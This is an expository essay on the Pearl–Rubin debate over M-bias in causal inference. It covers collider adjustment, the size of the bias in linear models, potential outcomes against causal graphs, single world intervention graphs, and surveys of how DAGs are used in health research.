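Rubin's 2007 paper on designing observational studies used propensity scores in an example from litigation against American tobacco companies. A person's propensity score is the probability of receiving the treatment, given their measured characteristics. Rubin's table of these characteristics began with seat-belt use. Comparing people with similar scores balances the measured characteristics between the treated and untreated groups.

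Ian Shrier asked in a 2008 letter to the journal *Statistics in Medicine* whether this method could increase bias. Shrier had a particular graph in mind:

T ← U → M ← W → Y

The graph looks like the letter M when U and W are drawn above the other three variables, so the error it can cause is called M-bias. Pearl later applied the graph to Rubin's example. U is a person's attitude to social norms, which affects smoking and seat-belt use. W is the same person's attitude to health and safety, which affects seat-belt use and lung disease. Neither attitude appears in the data.

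Seat-belt use is a collider, so adjusting for it opens a path between smoking and disease. Among people who wear seat belts, those who care little about social norms are more likely to smoke, and they probably wear a seat belt because they care about their health. Within this group, smoking is therefore associated with healthier habits, so it will look less harmful than it is.

According to Pearl, Rubin first replied that he was puzzled by the example and did not find graphs helpful. Three more letters followed in 2009, from Shrier, Pearl and Arvid Sjölander, whose letter was titled *Propensity scores and M‐structures*. Rubin then answered that to avoid conditioning on some observed covariates was "nonscientific ad hockery".

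He argued that it would be foolish not to adjust for gender. He also considered M-bias rare, because it requires imbalances in hidden variables to cancel out, and he held that Bayesian researchers should condition on everything they have observed. Pearl replied that gender is a bad test because the other variables in a study don't cause it, so it can't be a collider. He also argued that M-bias doesn't require cancellation, because it follows from the arrows whatever their strengths.

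Both sides had a reasonable argument on the Bayesian point. Someone who wants to predict whether a person smokes should use the fact that she wears a seat belt. A statistical model that includes the two hidden attitudes, and treats them as independent, can also use the seat-belt data without creating bias. Simply adding seat-belt use to a regression or a propensity score does create bias. The discussion moved to Andrew Gelman's blog, where *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (Gelman, 2009) explored the differences between the two. Pearl (2009), in *Resolution is Fast Approaching*, welcomed Gelman's conclusion that conditioning "depends on how the model is set up" and said he had been arguing exactly that.

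Shrier asked whether adjustment could ever increase bias, and the graph shows that it can. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, explains that using a propensity score doesn't prevent this because, with enough data, it leaves the same bias as any other adjustment for the same variables. But the graph can't show whether the bias is large enough to worry about.

### How large the bias is

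Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out the size for linear models. They scale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that smoking has no effect on disease. The arrows have these strengths, called path coefficients:

U → T: a, U → M: b, W → M: c, W → Y: d

The correlation between T and M is then ab, and between M and Y it is cd. T and Y are uncorrelated, because the collider blocks the only path between them. When a regression predicts Y from both T and M, the coefficient of T is

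[r(T, Y) − r(T, M) × r(M, Y)] / [1 − r(T, M)²] = −abcd / [1 − (ab)²]

where r is a correlation. If all four coefficients are 0.5, this is −0.0625 / 0.9375, or about −0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in smoking would appear to lower disease by 0.07 standard deviations, although it does nothing.

| All four path coefficients | Estimate after adjusting for M (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.0016 |
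| 0.3 | −0.0082 |
| 0.5 | −0.067 |
| 0.7 | −0.32 |

The bias is roughly a product of four fractions, so it is small when the arrows are weak and grows quickly as they get stronger. Collecting more data doesn't reduce it. A bias of −0.07 hardly matters if the true effect is 0.5, but it would reverse the sign of a true effect of 0.05.

Ding and Miratrix doubt that the two attitudes are independent, since income and family background probably affect both. In that case, the estimate is biased without adjustment as well. With path coefficients of 0.5, their formulas give:

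| Correlation between U and W | Error without adjusting | Error after adjusting for M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | −0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | −0.044 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | −0.026 |

Once the correlation exceeds about 0.18, adjusting for seat-belt use is better. Attitudes to health probably affect smoking too, and with that arrow added, adjusting is also better when all the coefficients are equal.

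M can also be both a collider and a confounder. If M affects T and Y directly and all six path coefficients are 0.2, the error is 0.056 without adjusting for M and −0.0017 with it. When Ding and Miratrix varied the coefficients while keeping all six equal, adjusting was better over about 75% of the possible range. That figure doesn't measure how often adjusting is better in real studies, where the coefficients are unlikely to be equal.

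Ding and Miratrix also examined three M-graphs published by other researchers and found plausible extra arrows in each. In one graph, family income in childhood affects a person's later circumstances and whether the person's mother had diabetes, and the mother's genetic risk affects the person's own diabetes. The graph has no arrow from childhood income to the person's diabetes, though income could affect it directly. They conclude that adjusting for everything measured before treatment is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases.

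So Pearl was right that the bias follows from the structure, but Rubin's advice may still do little harm in many studies. Ding and Miratrix needed both notations to reach this conclusion, using graphs to set out the possible causal structures and algebra to find out which mistake would be worse.

### What potential outcomes can express

Rubin's objections to graphs go beyond M-bias. In *Rejoinder to Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006), he called them "more ambiguous and more confusing" than potential outcomes, as well as less flexible and less formal, though he allowed that this might be a matter of taste. He told Li and Mealli that a causal question requires a real or hypothetical experiment in which someone could intervene. An arrow from obesity to early death, for example, doesn't specify whether a person would lose weight through diet,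 surgery or illness, and these could have different effects. Writing Y(1) and Y(0) prompts the question of what 1 and 0 stand for, though it doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

Design matters more to Rubin than the choice of formula. Rubin (2008) argues that researchers should plan an observational study to resemble a randomised experiment before they look at any outcomes, and should reject a data set that lacks important variables or has too little overlap between treated and untreated people. If every severely ill patient in the drug example had received the drug, the graph would be the same and would still show that researchers should adjust for severity, but they would have no untreated severe cases to compare with.

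Potential outcomes may also require fewer assumptions. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) points out that a researcher who uses them doesn't have to specify every conditional independence among her variables. In a randomised trial, the design ensures that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, so she can justify that assumption without graphing everything else that affects recovery.

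The economist Guido Imbens, who has worked with Rubin, defends potential outcomes in more detail in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). He recommends Pearl's books and agrees that graphs illustrate assumptions well and simplify some questions about complex models with many variables. But he thinks potential outcomes suit much of economics better, partly because some of the field's central assumptions are easy to write in potential-outcome notation and hard to draw.

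One of these is monotonicity. Suppose a trial randomly offers a treatment to half its participants. Of those with the offer, 60% take the treatment and 50% recover. Of those without it, 20% obtain the treatment anyway and 42% recover. Monotonicity means that the offer never discourages anyone from taking the treatment:

T(1) ≥ T(0) for every person

where T(1) is 1 if she would take the treatment with the offer, and T(0) is 1 if she would take it without. Then 20% would take it in either case, 40% never would, and the other 40% take it only if they have the offer. If the offer affects recovery only through the treatment, this last group accounts for the whole difference of 8 points. The treatment therefore raises its recovery rate by 8/40, or 20 points.

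Without monotonicity, 50% of people might take the treatment only with the offer and 10% only without it. The treatment rates would be the same, but the 8 points would now mix the effects on two groups. The graph looks the same in both cases, with an arrow from the offer to the treatment. It does show the other assumption clearly, because it has no arrow from the offer to recovery.

Economists already think in potential outcomes when they draw a demand curve, which gives the quantity people would buy at each possible price. According to Imbens, much of their work relies on a few standard research designs with few variables, where the assumptions that identify the effect are already settled. The remaining difficulties are estimation, differences between people and the choice of policy, and the potential-outcomes literature offers more practical help with these. He complains that books on causal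 graphs rely on "toy" models instead of detailed empirical examples, and that their methods give answers only to someone who can already supply the full graph.

A defender of graphs could reply that economists need an equivalent assumption whether or not they draw it, and that drawing it would make it easier to challenge. The lack of examples in 2019 is also weak evidence about what graphs could do. But Imbens's monotonicity example doesn't depend on how many examples exist, because it shows something that an ordinary causal graph leaves out.

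### What an arrow means

A graph of arrows without loops is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Philip Dawid (2010), who introduced the ⊥⊥ notation, warns that such graphs seem to offer a way to draw causal conclusions from conditional independences in data. A reader who treats a Bayes net as a causal graph has added an assumption about what would happen if someone intervened.

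The graphs T → Y and Y → T are Markov equivalent, but read causally, they differ on whether changing T would change Y. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) surveys the meanings people give to such graphs and prefers a version that shows interventions explicitly. It adds a node F, which isn't a random variable, to record whether T arises naturally or someone sets it to a chosen value.

Adding F makes the two graphs imply different independences. F → T → Y implies Y ⊥⊥ F | T, so a given value of T predicts the same distribution for Y whether T arose naturally or someone set it. F → T ← Y implies Y ⊥⊥ F, so intervening on T does not change Y. If a hidden variable U affects both T and Y in the first graph, T is a collider between F and U. Conditioning on T then opens the path from F to Y through U, and Y ⊥⊥ F | T no longer follows. All of these results can be read from the graphs with the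 ordinary d-separation test.

Dawid's warning is therefore not an argument against graphs. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes Dawid's framework as compatible with causal graphs in many respects. Pearl and Dawid disagree partly about how much of a graph's meaning the drawing should show rather than leave to the reader.

### Putting potential outcomes on the graph

Thomas Richardson and James Robins proposed a graph that contains potential outcomes. Richardson (2013), in *Single World Intervention Graphs (SWIGs)*, describes how to make one by splitting the treatment node in two. One half, T, is the treatment a person would naturally receive, and it keeps the incoming arrows. The other half, t, is the value someone assigns, and it keeps the outgoing arrows. Every variable that t affects becomes a potential outcome, so Y becomes Y(t).

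For the drug example, the new graph has arrows from S to T, from S to Y(t) and from t to Y(t). The only path from T to Y(t) goes through S, and conditioning on S blocks it. A reader who decides that the arrows are right can therefore conclude that Y(t) ⊥⊥ T | S, the ignorability condition for one treatment at a time, without having to judge it directly.

The same method settles the seat-belt question in Rubin's own notation. After the split, the path is T ← U → M ← W → Y(t). M blocks it, so Y(t) ⊥⊥ T holds without adjustment. Adjusting for M opens the path, and the graph no longer guarantees independence. Ignorability that holds without adjusting for a variable may therefore fail after adjusting for it, although it is natural to assume otherwise.

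The graphs are "single-world" because Y(0) and Y(1) never appear in the same graph. In a lecture, Richardson explains that the method assumes T ⊥⊥ Y(0) and T ⊥⊥ Y(1), but not the stronger assumption that T is independent of the pair. If Y(0) and Y(1) were two fair coin flips and T their exclusive-or, T would be independent of each but not of both together.

The restriction keeps the assumptions closer to what an experiment could check. *Chapter 8 Single World Intervention Graphs* distinguishes assumptions within one world, which some future experiment could in theory verify, from those that link two worlds, which no experiment could. Suppose a trial finds that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. The drug might cure 20% and harm nobody, or it might cure 60% and prevent the recovery of the 40% who would have got better without it. If each patient gets only one treatment,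 the recovery rates alone cannot show which is true.

Single world intervention graphs address Pearl's complaint about ignorability, but they don't express monotonicity, which compares T(1) with T(0) for the same person. They also add notation that researchers have to learn. *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (Bartels, 2026) uses them without potential outcomes, to represent the observed distribution and the one that would result from an intervention.

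### What published graphs contain

*Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviews 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 144 of them made a graph available. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examines 72 graphs from four prestigious journals and excludes papers whose graphs could not be viewed.

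| | Tennant and colleagues | Deng and Du |
|---|---|---|
| Graph available | 144 of 234 articles | All, by selection |
| Published evidence cited for arrows | 8 of 144 | 11 of 72 |
| Analysis follows the graph | 101 of 234 reported an estimate using the variables it implied | 33 of 72 had no inconsistency |

The typical graph in the earlier survey had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables allow 66 arrows, so each of the 37 missing arrows is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. Tennant and colleagues regard these as stronger assumptions than the arrows. Neither survey gives a separate count of papers that justified their missing arrows. Tennant and colleagues found no article that reported checking its graph against the data, although some wrongly omitted arrows would show up as unexpected dependences.

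Few of these papers show how researchers judged that an arrow should be missing, even if Pearl is right that they can make that judgment. Only 3 of Deng and Du's 72 graphs showed a collider. Researchers may have had no colliders to worry about, or they may have drawn only the variables they already planned to adjust for. Either way, anyone using these graphs would seldom have seen a risk of M-bias.

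Even trained reviewers made mistakes reading the graphs. On their first attempt, Tennant and colleagues miscounted the variables or arrows in 56 of the 144 graphs, and they made more errors on larger graphs. Errors were less common in graphs whose arrows all ran from left to right or from top to bottom than in other graphs (30% against 41%), but the difference could be due to chance.

Most studies still don't mention a causal graph. Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues found that none of 228 studies from 2003 used a causal model to choose confounders, compared with 37 of 164 (23%) from 2023 (*Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies in High-Impact Medical and Epidemiological Journals*). Of the 2023 studies, 68 gave no justification for their choice. In *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025) reviewed articles from 2020 and 2021 on risk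 factors. Of the 58 that aimed to explain an outcome, only three showed a graph of the assumed causes. Eleven chose variables by first testing each one separately for statistical significance, a method that isn't designed to find confounders.

### Why surveys can't show whether graphs help

These surveys count what authors reported but do not assess whether the authors' conclusions were right. Deng and Du did not examine how departures from the graph related to the estimated effects, and Tennant and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the graphs were plausible. An analysis can perfectly follow a graph that is wrong, and an author who adds a variable missing from the graph may be correcting a mistake.

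A graph also reveals some problems that would exist without it. In Deng and Du's sample, 19 studies failed to adjust for every confounder in the graph, 15 of them because of missing data. A study with no graph could lack the same data and not be counted as inconsistent.

Tennant and colleagues say it remains contested whether causal graphs lead to more accurate estimates. Comparing the results of studies with and without graphs wouldn't resolve this, because researchers choose whether to draw one. Those who do may have more statistical training or be working on harder questions, and either difference would confound the comparison.

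An experiment could avoid this problem by giving many research teams the same observational data on a treatment whose effect a large randomised trial had already measured. Half the teams, chosen at random, would draw a causal graph before choosing their variables, and the other half would spend the same time writing out and defending an ignorability condition. Researchers could then compare the two notations by how close each team's estimate came to the trial's result.
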